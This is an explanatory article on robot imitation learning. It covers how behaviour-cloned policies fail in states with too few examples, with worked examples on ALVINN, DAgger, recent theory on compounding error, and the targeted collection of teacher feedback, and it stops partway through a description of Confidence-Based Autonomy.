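# Targeted Human Feedback Where a Learned Policy Has Too Few Examples

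## How a policy learns from examples and where it becomes unreliable

Learning from demonstration, also known as imitation learning, is a way of programming a robot by example. A person does the task, often by steering the robot through it, and a learning algorithm fits a controller to the recording. The teacher has to know the task but doesn't need to know how to program. In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz (2014) call the learned controller a policy and define it as a mapping from perceived state to desired behaviour. They add that a teacher cannot practically show the right behaviour for every situation the robot might meet, so the policy has to generalise from a sample. In targeted feedback, once a first version of the policy exists, the teacher spends the remaining effort on the situations it handles badly.

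### A cup on the right half of the table

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table one metre wide. At each instant, the policy receives a state (here, a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints) and returns an action (a small movement of the joints and gripper). A teacher guides the arm through the whole task twenty times, and each recording is called a demonstration. Each demonstration lasts ten seconds and contains twenty pairs of state and action per second, which gives 4,000 pairs in total. Because of where the teacher stood, the cup was always in the right half of the table.

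Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. Write *s*ᵢ for a recorded state, *a*ᵢ for the teacher's action in it and π for the policy. Training looks for the π that makes the total error small:

L(π) = Σᵢ ℓ(π(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the teacher's. The sum has no term for whether the arm ended up holding the cup or for any state outside the recordings.

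If the cup is at 72 cm, the teacher's demonstrations at 70 and 75 cm are enough to guide the policy. The correct movements for those two positions are nearly the same, so almost any smooth curve through them gives a usable movement in between. The demonstrations don't determine what the policy does when the cup is at 20 cm. One policy might move the hand to wherever the cup is, while another does the same but never goes further left than the 50 cm mark. The two are identical on the right half of the table, so they have the same L and the 4,000 pairs don't favour either. Which one training produces depends on the form of the model and on chance in the fitting process. A policy that copied the action from the most similar recorded state would close its gripper 30 cm from the cup.

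This problem is called distribution shift, which means that the states the policy encounters in use differ from those in its training data. Moving the cup can cause it, but so can the policy's own errors. For example, the cup might be at 72 cm, well inside the demonstrated half, but the hand comes in two centimetres too low. The teacher never made that mistake, so no recording contains a low hand beside a cup at 72 cm. The policy's next action is therefore partly a guess, and a bad guess moves the hand even further from the recorded states.

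### ALVINN and the driver who never strays

Researchers encountered this second problem early in work on autonomous driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road scenes. In *ALVINN*, the 1988 paper that introduced the system, he warned that a network trained on real human driving would need to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

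Pomerleau soon switched to real driving. A person drove for about five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image and the person's current steering direction. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the data never show the van returning after it has drifted off centre. Coverage is how densely the examples fill the states that the policy will meet, and it decreases as the person drives better.

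In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve so that the network could learn to return to its lane, but he rejected the idea. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van left the lane and on again for the return, or the network would learn to leave the lane too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

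So he manufactured the missing views. Software shifted and rotated each camera image into 14 others, which showed the road as if the van stood up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees away. Each new image needed its own steering label, and geometry supplied it: the correct arc is the one that brings the displaced van back to the point the driver was heading for. If that point lies a distance *l* ahead, and the van would miss it by a distance *d* if it drove straight on, the arc has radius

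r = (*l*² + *d*²) / 2*d*

When *l* is 10 metres and *d* is half a metre, the radius is about 100 metres, which is a gentle turn. Doubling *d* roughly halves the radius.

Pomerleau tested the idea on 100 metres of bicycle path, using three networks that had each trained on the same number of images from a different stretch. The network trained on unaltered images soon drove off the right side. The network trained with shifted views followed the whole stretch, averaging 28.9 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The third network also used shifted views, but kept a buffer of 200 older images so that the most recent road could not dominate training. It averaged 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

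Because the number of images was equal, this is good evidence that the mix of examples matters, not just the amount. It is weaker evidence that the shifted views helped by teaching recovery. The training stretch ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributed the first network's exit to overlearning that turn. Shifted views would reduce that overlearning whether or not they taught recovery.

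Artificial examples can also mislead. An early version of the software filled the blank edge of a shifted image by smearing nearby pixels sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which real images do not have. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 real test images by 37 per cent. The approach also works only because, on roads, the right action in an unvisited state can be calculated geometrically from the action in a visited one. No such formula gives the right grasp for a cup that has tipped over and rolled, so a person has to demonstrate it.

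Shifted views still left some situations uncovered. During a typical four-minute training run, the network encountered few or no passing cars. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) attributes erratic driving when one appeared later to this "lack of coverage". He modelled what such rare scenes look like and added them to the training set. A network trained with this technique on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles on its own.

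The same problem has occurred with far larger datasets. Waymo, the self-driving company, trained a driving model by imitation on the equivalent of 30 million examples. It handled stop signs and traffic lights properly, but The Register (2018) reported that it often got stuck behind parked cars or crashed into them. People seldom get into near-collisions, so even 30 million examples contained few of them.

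By then, the robotics literature had long treated this problem as standard. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) ends its account of the field with the method's limitations, including states that were never demonstrated. In Argall's doctoral thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*, when a robot performs badly in an area the demonstrations missed, the teacher can use that run to correct the policy. A later set of lecture slides, *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010), lists "dataset sparsity" alongside the suboptimal demonstrator, a weakness that needs a different remedy.

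### Why a region is weak

A region is a set of similar states, such as all those with the cup near the left edge of the table. A region is weak if the policy often fails there. Whether more examples are worth collecting depends on why the policy fails, and knowing that it fails is not enough to tell why.

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples, which makes the states there unfamiliar to the policy. The left half of the table is such a region, and sharp curves were one for ALVINN. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau found that a network trained on simulated roads with gentler bends became unreliable when the real road turned sharply. Adding examples directly addresses the shortage, provided they come from states that the policy will meet. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, which judges a dataset by how well it keeps the policy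 among familiar states, finds that more diverse states do not always help.

Whether a situation is familiar to a policy also depends on which features the policy uses, and a teacher can easily misjudge them. ALVINN learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. When it drove back along the same road, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau analysed the network and found that it detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The network had no examples with the ditch on that side, although a person would have seen the same road.

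A policy can also be unreliable because its examples conflict. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, call a state ambiguous when the policy cannot choose between several actions with certainty, typically because the teacher acted differently in states that look alike. In their example, an obstacle is straight ahead with free space on both sides. Left and right are equally good, so people pick one arbitrarily each time and the recordings contradict each other. ALVINN had this problem at a fork, where its output could contain two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering swung between them. With the cup, the teacher might sometimes reach around from the left and sometimes from the right, and a policy that averages the two sends the hand straight into the cup.

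More examples can sharpen the border between two actions if sensor noise has blurred it, but not if the teacher keeps choosing between them arbitrarily. Chernova and Veloso report this limit in their own system, which asks the teacher for help whenever its confidence is low. Where the teacher's choices are arbitrary, "a persistent region of low confidence" remains and the system keeps asking for help. The remedy is for the teacher to settle on one action or for the policy to represent both, and Chernova and Veloso built an extension that represents both.

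Examples may also conflict because the teacher knows something the policy does not. If the teacher grips a full cup differently from an empty one and the camera cannot see into the cup, the examples will conflict however many there are, and the robot needs another sensor. Stanford AI Lab researchers describe a subtler case, in which people's actions depend partly on what they just did and on the device they use to control the robot, and the state may not include either.

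Finally, some regions stay weak despite plenty of consistent examples because the task is hard there. The far corner of the table may be at the limit of the arm's reach, or the cup may stand so close to a wall that the gripper has only millimetres of clearance. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, notes that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and that one arm can make movements another can't. If the difficulty is precision, extra examples may help, because the correct action changes quickly from one state to the next and the policy needs examples closer together. Extra examples can't help if the arm is too short to reach the object.

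Counting failures is not enough to tell these causes apart. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late, and checking each explanation requires different evidence. A similar problem arose earlier with ALVINN's training data. Pomerleau at one point kept the images with the highest error in the training buffer, reasoning that the network needed practice on them. But the driver's attention sometimes lapsed, and an image with a wrong steering label stayed in the buffer because the network did not reproduce the mistake. High error can therefore result from either a new situation or a bad example, and the size of the error is not enough to distinguish them.

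### Finding a weak region and choosing the feedback

A teacher can look for weak regions in three ways.

- Watch the policy fail. Running it with the cup in many places and noting the misses finds weak regions of every cause, but it costs robot time and sometimes a cup.
- Read a warning signal, a number computed during the run that should rise when the policy is unreliable. Chernova and Veloso use two. One is the distance from the current state to the nearest training example, with an alarm at three times the average spacing in the data. The other is the policy's confidence in its chosen action.
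- Map the coverage. Plotting the cup positions in the recordings shows the empty left half before the arm has moved at all. The map is blind to conflicts and to hard spots, and someone has to decide what to plot. A map of road surfaces would not have exposed ALVINN's ditch.

Chernova and Veloso need both the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest example because each detects a problem the other misses. If the examples of a single action form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, and only the distance shows that there are no examples nearby. Where two actions overlap in a crowded region, the distance is small, and only the drop in confidence shows that the choice of action is uncertain.

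Once the teacher has found the region, the feedback can take three forms. A whole demonstration shows the task from the beginning, with the cup now on the left. It needs no special equipment, but much of the recording may repeat what the policy already does well. A correction begins where the teacher takes over from a policy that is going wrong, so it records the low hand and how to recover from it, which a skilled teacher's demonstrations leave out. With an action label, the teacher gives the right action for one state. Labels work well for a choice among a few options, such as which lane to take, but poorly for an arm, since few people can look at a picture and name the right movement for seven joints. DAgger is a procedure that retrains the policy on action labels for the states the policy reached. Authors use these terms differently, and Chernova and Veloso call a single action label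 a demonstration.

The form of feedback affects which states and actions the new data cover. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012), in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, compared feedback on a mobile robot's own runs with further demonstrations. The two produced data in different areas of the state and action spaces, and the feedback improved the policy more while adding fewer examples. Their method is also practical for a moving robot because the teacher can comment on a run afterwards, without returning the robot to the exact state in which it went wrong.

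## Mathematical reasons why examples in weak regions help

Adding examples in a weak region is worth the teacher's next hour if the robot encounters that region often and errors there fall quickly as examples accumulate. A short calculation can weigh these two conditions against each other, but it leaves out how one mistake can lead to the next, which needs different mathematics.

### Dividing examples between regions

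Suppose the states that a policy meets fall into separate regions. Write *f*ᵢ for the share of use that falls in region *i*, and *e*ᵢ for the policy's error rate there. The total error is then

E = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *e*ᵢ

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) start from the same sum to study how many training examples to collect from each group in a population. A region of the table can be treated as a group.

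The calculation also needs a rule for how error falls as examples accumulate. Here the error rate is assumed to be 1/√*n* for *n* examples in a region, a common rate in statistics, so four times as many examples halve the error. Region A is the right half of the table, where the robot finds 90 per cent of its cups and has 100 examples, so its error rate there is 10 per cent. Region B is the left half, where it finds the other 10 per cent of cups. The teacher has by now recorded 4 examples there, so the error rate is 50 per cent. The total error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%.

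The teacher has time for 21 more examples. The best place for them depends on how often the robot meets region B:

| | B is 10% of use | B is 1% of use |
|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| 21 more in A (121 and 4) | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| 21 more in B (100 and 25) | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The new examples cut B's error rate from 50 to 20 per cent in both columns. This lowers total error by three percentage points when B makes up a tenth of use, but by only 0.3 of a point when it makes up a hundredth. Putting the same examples in A cuts A's error rate only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, but that reduction applies to nearly every cup.

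The best split follows from the value of one more example. Adding an example to region *i* lowers the total error by about *f*ᵢ / (2*n*ᵢ^(3/2)), the rate at which *f*ᵢ/√*n*ᵢ falls. If this value were higher in one region than in another, moving an example there would reduce the total. At the best split the values are therefore equal, which makes *n*ᵢ^(3/2) proportional to *f*ᵢ, and so

*n*ᵢ ∝ *f*ᵢ^(2/3)

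If region B accounts for 10 per cent of use, it should get about 19 per cent of the examples, or 23 or 24 out of 125. Putting all 21 new examples into B brings it to 25, which is practically the best possible. Splitting the 125 in proportion to use would give a total error of 11.3 per cent, and splitting them evenly 12.6 per cent. If B accounted for only 1 per cent of use, it should get about 4.5 per cent of the examples, or five or six. It already has four, so nearly all the new ones would belong in A, even though B's error rate is five times as high.

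Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if error falls along the same curve in every group, the allocation with the lowest total error gives small groups more than their share of the population. They trace the study of such allocations to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on survey sampling.

Their model also includes two terms that the cup calculation leaves out. One falls as the total number of examples grows, wherever they come from, because practice at gripping on the right may also help on the left. The other is a constant, the error that remains however many examples are added. This constant can change which region the teacher should target. If B's 50 per cent error arises because the arm can't reach half the cups there, 21 examples in B leave the total at 14 per cent, and A is the better choice. The teacher can check for this by adding a few examples to B and measuring whether the error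 falls. Rolf and colleagues found that a small first sample can guide later collection.

An alternative to collecting more examples from B is to give the existing four more weight in training. In tests by Rolf and colleagues, this kind of reweighting helped, but less than a well-chosen dataset did. Heavy weights also magnify whatever is peculiar about those four examples.

More recent experiments give a reason not to take the two-thirds rule literally. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took classifiers that already had some training and trained them further on 11 mixtures of equal size, varying one subgroup's share from none to all of the examples. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when the further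 training included no images from that source. Neither scarcity in the earlier training nor poor initial accuracy predicted which subgroups would benefit, but the gain was larger where the model's internal representations of the two subgroups were further apart. When Alloula and colleagues fitted error curves of the kind Rolf and colleagues use, small changes in the data altered the fits substantially.

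These were image and text classifiers, but many robot policies also start from a pretrained model, and that pretraining may already have supplied what a region with few examples needs. The rule is therefore a better guide to direction than to exact numbers. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a dropped cup on the left did ten times the damage, its frequency would need ten times the weight.

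### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

The sum over regions treats the frequencies *f*ᵢ as fixed, but in a task with many steps they depend on the policy. The region where the hand is low beside the cup has frequency zero while the teacher controls the arm, so behaviour cloning gives it no weight. Its frequency rises once the policy controls the arm.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a run lasts *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 (useful) and 1 (wasted). Let ε be the average probability, over the states the teacher visits, that the policy chooses a different action from the teacher.

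Until the policy first deviates, it is in the same states the teacher would be in. The probability that the first deviation comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε*ₜ*, the error rate on the teacher's states at that step. After the deviation, the policy may be among states with no examples. In the worst case it wastes every remaining step, and there are at most *T* of them. Adding up over all steps gives an extra cost of at most *T*(ε₁ + … + ε*ₜ* + …). The error rates average ε, so they sum to *T*ε, and

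J(π) ≤ J(π*) + *T*²ε

where J is the expected cost of a run and π* is the teacher's policy. The theorem assumes only that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that ε counts every disagreement with the teacher, or overstates their number.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy agrees with the teacher in 999 of 1,000 decisions, and the bound allows 10 wasted steps per run. If any mistake ends the run, because the cup rolls off the table, the policy makes one in 9.5 per cent of runs and wastes 4.9 steps per run, averaged over all runs. The bound is about twice as high because it counts each mistake as if it came at the start. In a run of 200 steps, the average waste is 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much, although the policy is just as accurate. This growth with the square of the run's length is called compounding error.

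Not every mistake adds that much to the cost of a run. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the hand comes in low and the teacher needs five steps to lift it and return, *u* is 5. A task is recoverable if *u* is small compared with *T*.

Now imagine a run in which the policy controls the first *t* steps and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if it disagrees with the teacher there, and then by at most *u*. Getting from a run entirely under the teacher's control to one entirely under the policy's takes *T* such changes. Therefore

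J(π) ≤ J(π*) + *uT*ε

With *u* = 5 and the same *T* and ε, the bound is 0.5 wasted steps instead of 10. But ε is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, a rate that behaviour cloning neither measures nor minimises. If *u* is as large as *T*, the two bounds are the same. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that the quadratic growth is unavoidable for some tasks even if the learner can question the teacher.

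### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to lower the error rate on the policy's own states. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The teacher does the task several times, and the recorded states and actions form the first dataset.
2. The learning algorithm fits a policy to the dataset.
3. The robot runs this policy, and the computer stores the states it reaches.
4. The teacher labels each of these states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
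5. The computer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After *N* rounds, the policy that does best in validation becomes the final one.

If the hand comes in two centimetres low in an early round, the teacher labels that state with an upward movement, and the next policy has an example of the recovery. Once the policy has corrected that fault, later runs contain more of whatever faults remain. DAgger therefore collects examples in weak regions without anyone identifying them, but only in regions the policy reaches. If the cup always starts on the right during training, no round produces a label for a cup on the left.

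The teacher can optionally control a fraction β of the steps during data collection. Early policies make so many mistakes that they reach states no later policy will visit, and the teacher's control reduces the data wasted on those states. The fraction must shrink towards zero so that the data increasingly come from the policy's own runs.

The proof depends on keeping all the earlier data. Each round is like a move in a repeated game, in which the algorithm picks a policy and then measures its loss on the states that policy reached. Choosing the policy that would have done best on all rounds so far is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If the average loss is low, at least one of the policies must have a low loss on the states it reached, and the recoverability bound then applies to that policy.

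For some policy among the *N*, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + *uT*ε*_N* + a constant

Here ε*_N* is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on all the states collected. With *T* = 100, *u* = 5 and ε*_N* = 0.001, the middle term is 0.5 wasted steps. The constant may well be larger than this in such a short task, so the theorem is more informative about how the number of wasted steps grows in longer tasks.

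The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, with unlimited runs in each round. The loss must be bounded, at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the teacher, and strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and curves up from it in every direction. Linear policies can meet this last condition, but neural networks generally don't. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of *u*²*T*² rounds, which is 250,000 in this example before any constants. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments. In a kart-racing game, that was enough to produce a policy that never fell off the track, while more laps by the expert brought no improvement. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it greatly overstates how much labelling the method needs.

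### When demonstrations alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recorded demonstrations often avoids the quadratic penalty, even without labels on the policy's own runs. For more than a decade, the bounds above had seemed to show that recorded demonstrations carry this penalty and that such labels remove it. The paper studies behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/π(*a*|*s*)) over the recorded pairs. This loss is large when the policy gives the teacher's action a probability near zero.

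Let *R* be the most that a policy can lose in one run, *n* the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The extra cost is then at most

8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

The length of the run, *T*, does not appear in the bound. If a run either succeeds or fails, *R* = 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learned policy then fails at most 8.5 percentage points more often than the teacher, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000. If reward can instead be lost separately at each step, *R* = *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

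The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The cost of a run can exceed the teacher's only if the policy deviates from the teacher at some step, and then by at most *R*. Until the first deviation, the policy and the teacher are in the same states, so the probability of deviating at some point is the same whichever of them is in control. That probability can therefore be estimated from the teacher's recordings, and training with the logarithmic loss makes it small as *n* grows. The older argument multiplied the error rate per step by the number of steps, which overestimates the extra cost when a policy's mistakes cluster in a few runs.

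The theorem has several conditions:

- The teacher always takes the same action in the same state.
- The candidate policies include the teacher's own policy, an assumption called realizability.
- The same parameters govern every step of the run, so that longer runs don't require a larger set of candidates.
- The demonstrations start from the same distribution of situations as the runs in use.

The last condition matters most for the cup. If all the recordings have the cup on the right, the theorem applies only to cups on the right. The theorem weakens the case for using corrections to fix compounding error, but not the case for demonstrations from starting positions that the teacher has missed.

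Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction brings no general gain under these conditions. They constructed a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and *u* = 1 in which every learner loses at least a constant times *T*/*n*, even one that receives the teacher's labels for all its own runs. Their experiments fit the theory. Policies trained on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game did no worse relative to the expert as the runs became longer. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer strings require. In all these tests the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design.

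They also describe special cases where interaction helps a great deal. One is a two-step task in which the teacher's behaviour at the first step is complicated and partly random, while the second step is easy to learn and can make up for anything done at the first. A learner with only recordings has to copy the complicated behaviour. With DAgger, it can do the first step badly and learn to correct for that at the second. Something similar could happen if a teacher moves the hand to the cup along a different elaborate path each time, although any path would do.

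In another case, closer to targeted feedback, the teacher never visits a particular state, but its action there would immediately show which of two policies is correct. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs. DAgger doesn't benefit, because nothing leads its policies to that state. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but it proves that choosing the state to ask about can be better than waiting for the policy to reach a useful one.

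Realizability often fails in practice. The learner may have a smaller network than its teacher, or only a camera when the teacher can both see and touch. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners that cannot represent the teacher's policy but can represent its value function, which predicts how well a run will go after each possible action if the teacher then continues. Their algorithm queries the teacher along the learner's own runs, and they proved that the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the run's length. They also proved that no learner restricted to recordings can match this in general. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. It also did better there than DAgger, which is interactive too, so the gain did not come from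 interaction alone.

### Counting labels instead of runs

Foster and colleagues count whole runs. When a teacher labels a policy's run afterwards, each label takes effort, and 100 labels from the same run may be largely redundant. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore repeated the comparison, measuring the teacher's effort by the number of labelled states.

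Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run and asks the teacher for the right action there. It updates the policy and starts again. After *N* labels and with *B* candidate policies, the extra cost is at most

*uT* (log *B* + 2 log(1/δ)) / *N*

The proof assumes a consistent teacher, realizability and a known kind of no-regret update. Suppose one such label costs *C* times as much as one recorded pair from a demonstration. For the price of *N* labels, the teacher could record *CN*/*T* demonstrations, for which Foster's theorem gives a bound proportional to *RT* log *B* / (*CN*). Stagger has the better guarantee if *C* is well below *R*/*u*.

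With *R* = 100 and *u* = 5, this threshold is 20, so a label can cost several times as much as a recorded pair and still be worth collecting. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, *u* equals *R* and the threshold is 1. Stagger then has no advantage, because *C* is never below 1. For a run that either succeeds or fails, *R* is 1, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can reduce the chance of success. If the teacher could still rescue the run 95 times in 100 after a wrong action, *u* is 0.05 and the threshold is again 20.

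The two papers are consistent. In Foster's two-state task with *T* = 100, getting the loss down to about one step takes on the order of 100 runs, whatever the method. If the teacher records or labels every step, that is on the order of 10,000 labels. Stagger takes one label from each run, so it needs only on the order of 100 labels, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs. Li and Zhang assume that runs take no effort. This is reasonable in a simulator, where Stagger matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half the labels. With a physical robot, someone has to put the cup back after each run. Li and Zhang also leave out the effort of giving a continuous correction, which may be less than the effort of labelling each of its states separately.

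They then combined the two sources of data. Warm-Stagger first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations, and continues with single labels from there. Their example of its advantage is a walk along the edge of a cliff:

- On the edge, any wrong action means a fatal fall.
- Now and then the walker drifts onto a safe slope, from which the right action leads back to the edge.
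- A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area. The teacher never goes there, but would know how to leave.

A policy trained only on demonstrations learns to walk along the edge, but it eventually makes a wrong move on the slope and stays in the rest area until the run ends, because no demonstration shows how to leave. A policy that starts with only labels keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. With some demonstrations of the edge and one label in the rest area, the policy does as well as the teacher.

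Li and Zhang proved that the difference can be very large. In a task with *S* states, about *S*/*T* demonstrations and a constant number of labels are enough for Warm-Stagger. A policy trained on demonstrations alone still loses a fixed fraction of the run after a number of demonstrations proportional to *S*, as does one trained with Stagger alone after a number of labels proportional to *TS*. In a simulation with 1,000 slope states, behaviour cloning performed poorly even when the demonstrations covered 80 per cent of them. Li and Zhang built the task to make this point, so it does not show how common such tasks are. But it has the structure that targeted feedback relies on, because the demonstrations cover all of the task except a small region that the teacher never enters.

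### The fewest examples an ideal teacher needs

The error curve 1/√*n* applies when examples arrive at random within a region. A teacher who chooses each example can sometimes do far better, and the teaching dimension measures how few examples such a teacher needs. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, define it in terms of concepts, which are rules that assign a label to every possible case. The learner knows the set of possible concepts and discards those that conflict with the examples. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that can rule out every other concept in the set. The teaching dimension of the whole set is the largest of these numbers.

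Suppose a robot with two arms should use its left arm for cups up to a certain point on a line and its right arm beyond it. There are 100 possible cup positions, one centimetre apart, and the boundary lies between positions 37 and 38. A teacher who knows this can show the left arm at 37 and the right arm at 38, and the learner can work out the other 98 positions. The teaching dimension, the number of examples a teacher needs, is therefore two. A learner that chooses its own questions needs about seven, because each answer can halve the range where the boundary might be. If the positions come up at random, the learner needs 150 examples on average to see both neighbours of the boundary.

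The same idea works for rules with several conditions. Suppose the robot should pick up an object only if it is a cup, upright and empty, and each object has ten yes-or-no features. The teacher shows one acceptable object, then another that differs from it in all seven irrelevant features. The teacher then shows three near misses, each of which violates exactly one condition. These five examples determine the correct answer for all 1,024 combinations of features.

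Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to policies in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*. Their learner scores each action with a weighted sum of features and takes the highest-scoring one. In their game, a board has six slots, and the rule is to pick the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost one if several tie. Two well-chosen demonstrations teach the whole rule, even though there are 15,624 possible boards. Each demonstration implies that the chosen action scores higher than every alternative, which limits the possible weights. Most of these limits follow from a few others, so the teacher needs to show only boards that supply those few.

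Within a weak region, the most useful examples are often those where the correct action changes. A hundred examples at the two ends of the table leave the arm boundary uncertain, while two examples beside it are enough to locate it. This gives the teacher a different target than a coverage map would.

The results depend on an unusually well-informed teacher. Bharti and colleagues assume the teacher knows the learner's features and how it uses the examples. Even then, finding the smallest set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but they give a fast method that comes provably close to the smallest set. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) points out that the analysis does not apply directly to novices teaching real tasks, where the task's structure and the learning method are less clearly described. Cakmak and Thomaz found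 that people often don't choose the best examples on their own, but do better with instructions.

### Inconsistent teachers and examples that do harm

Most of these proofs assume a teacher who always does the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues also analysed teachers whose actions in the same state vary. In general, the loss then falls in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Interaction does not remove this need for extra demonstrations in general. Their standard of success is the teacher's average result, so a policy that copies the teacher exactly, mistakes included, counts as perfect.

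*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. Its teacher takes a random action with probability η and a good one otherwise, and the learner should do as well as the teacher would without these slips. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the run length *T* once η exceeds about 1/*T*. For example, if the teacher slips in 5 per cent of steps, only one 100-step recording in 169 is free of slips, so the recordings seldom show the later part of a clean run. With labels on the learner's own runs, the required number grows only polynomially, because a slip spoils a single label and does not change the rest of the run.

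This result restores an advantage for interaction even when the learner can represent the teacher's policy. The main version assumes that the learner knows how often the teacher makes mistakes and what kind. Without that knowledge, the proof requires the correct action to remain more common than any single wrong one. This condition fails if the teacher reaches around an obstacle equally often from the left and the right, or usually makes the same mistake.

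Without realizability, new examples can also make the policy worse elsewhere. Suppose a simple policy can use only one grip width for all cups, but cups on the right need 6 cm and cups on the left need 8 cm. With 100 examples from the right and 4 from the left, the width with the smallest squared error is 6.08 cm. Another 21 examples from the left move it to 6.4 cm. If the gripper tolerates an error of 3 mm, the first width works on the right, where 90 per cent of the cups are, but the second fails on both sides. A policy that could adjust its grip to the cup's position would not have this problem, and assuming realizability means assuming that the policy can do so.

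This kind of conflict makes ε*_N* larger in DAgger's bound, because no single policy fits all the collected states well. The mixture of data can matter even without a conflict. When Ross and colleagues trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros., the early rounds produced many near-identical records of Mario stuck against an obstacle. Letting the expert control the game for part of the time, and reducing that share over the rounds, gave more varied data and slightly raised the average distance travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030.

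Adding examples from a group does not always improve performance on that group. Alloula and colleagues cite medical-imaging studies in which accuracy on images of women stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as women's share of the training images rose. A teacher who adds examples on the left of the table therefore has to test the new policy on both sides.

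## Simulator experiments on who should choose the next example

Examples from a policy's weak regions may be valuable, but a person or a program has to find those regions. In a human-gated procedure, the teacher watches the policy and decides when to step in, while in a robot-gated procedure, the program stops the robot and signals for help. Gao and colleagues list both alongside expert queries such as DAgger's, in which the teacher labels the states the policy reached. Simulators are convenient for comparing these methods because crashes are harmless and researchers can give every policy the same test.

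In 2009, before DAgger, Chernova and Veloso introduced Confidence-Based Autonomy, a procedure that combines requests from the learner with corrections from the teacher. They also tested each part separately, which gave an early comparison of the two.

### How the learner decides when to ask

The policy is a classifier that picks one of a few fixed actions and returns a confidence in its choice. Training can start with no examples at all, in which case the teacher controls every step. After that, the program does the following each time the robot finishes an action:

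1. It reads the current state and measures the distance to the nearest stored example.
2. The classifier returns an action and a confidence.
3. If the distance is below one threshold and the confidence is above another, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the robot stops and asks for the right action. The teacher's answer joins the training data, the program updates the classifier and both thresholds, and the robot does what the teacher chose.

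The program keeps reading the state while it waits. If the surroundings change and the new state passes both tests, the robot carries on without an answer. This assumes the robot can safely pause.

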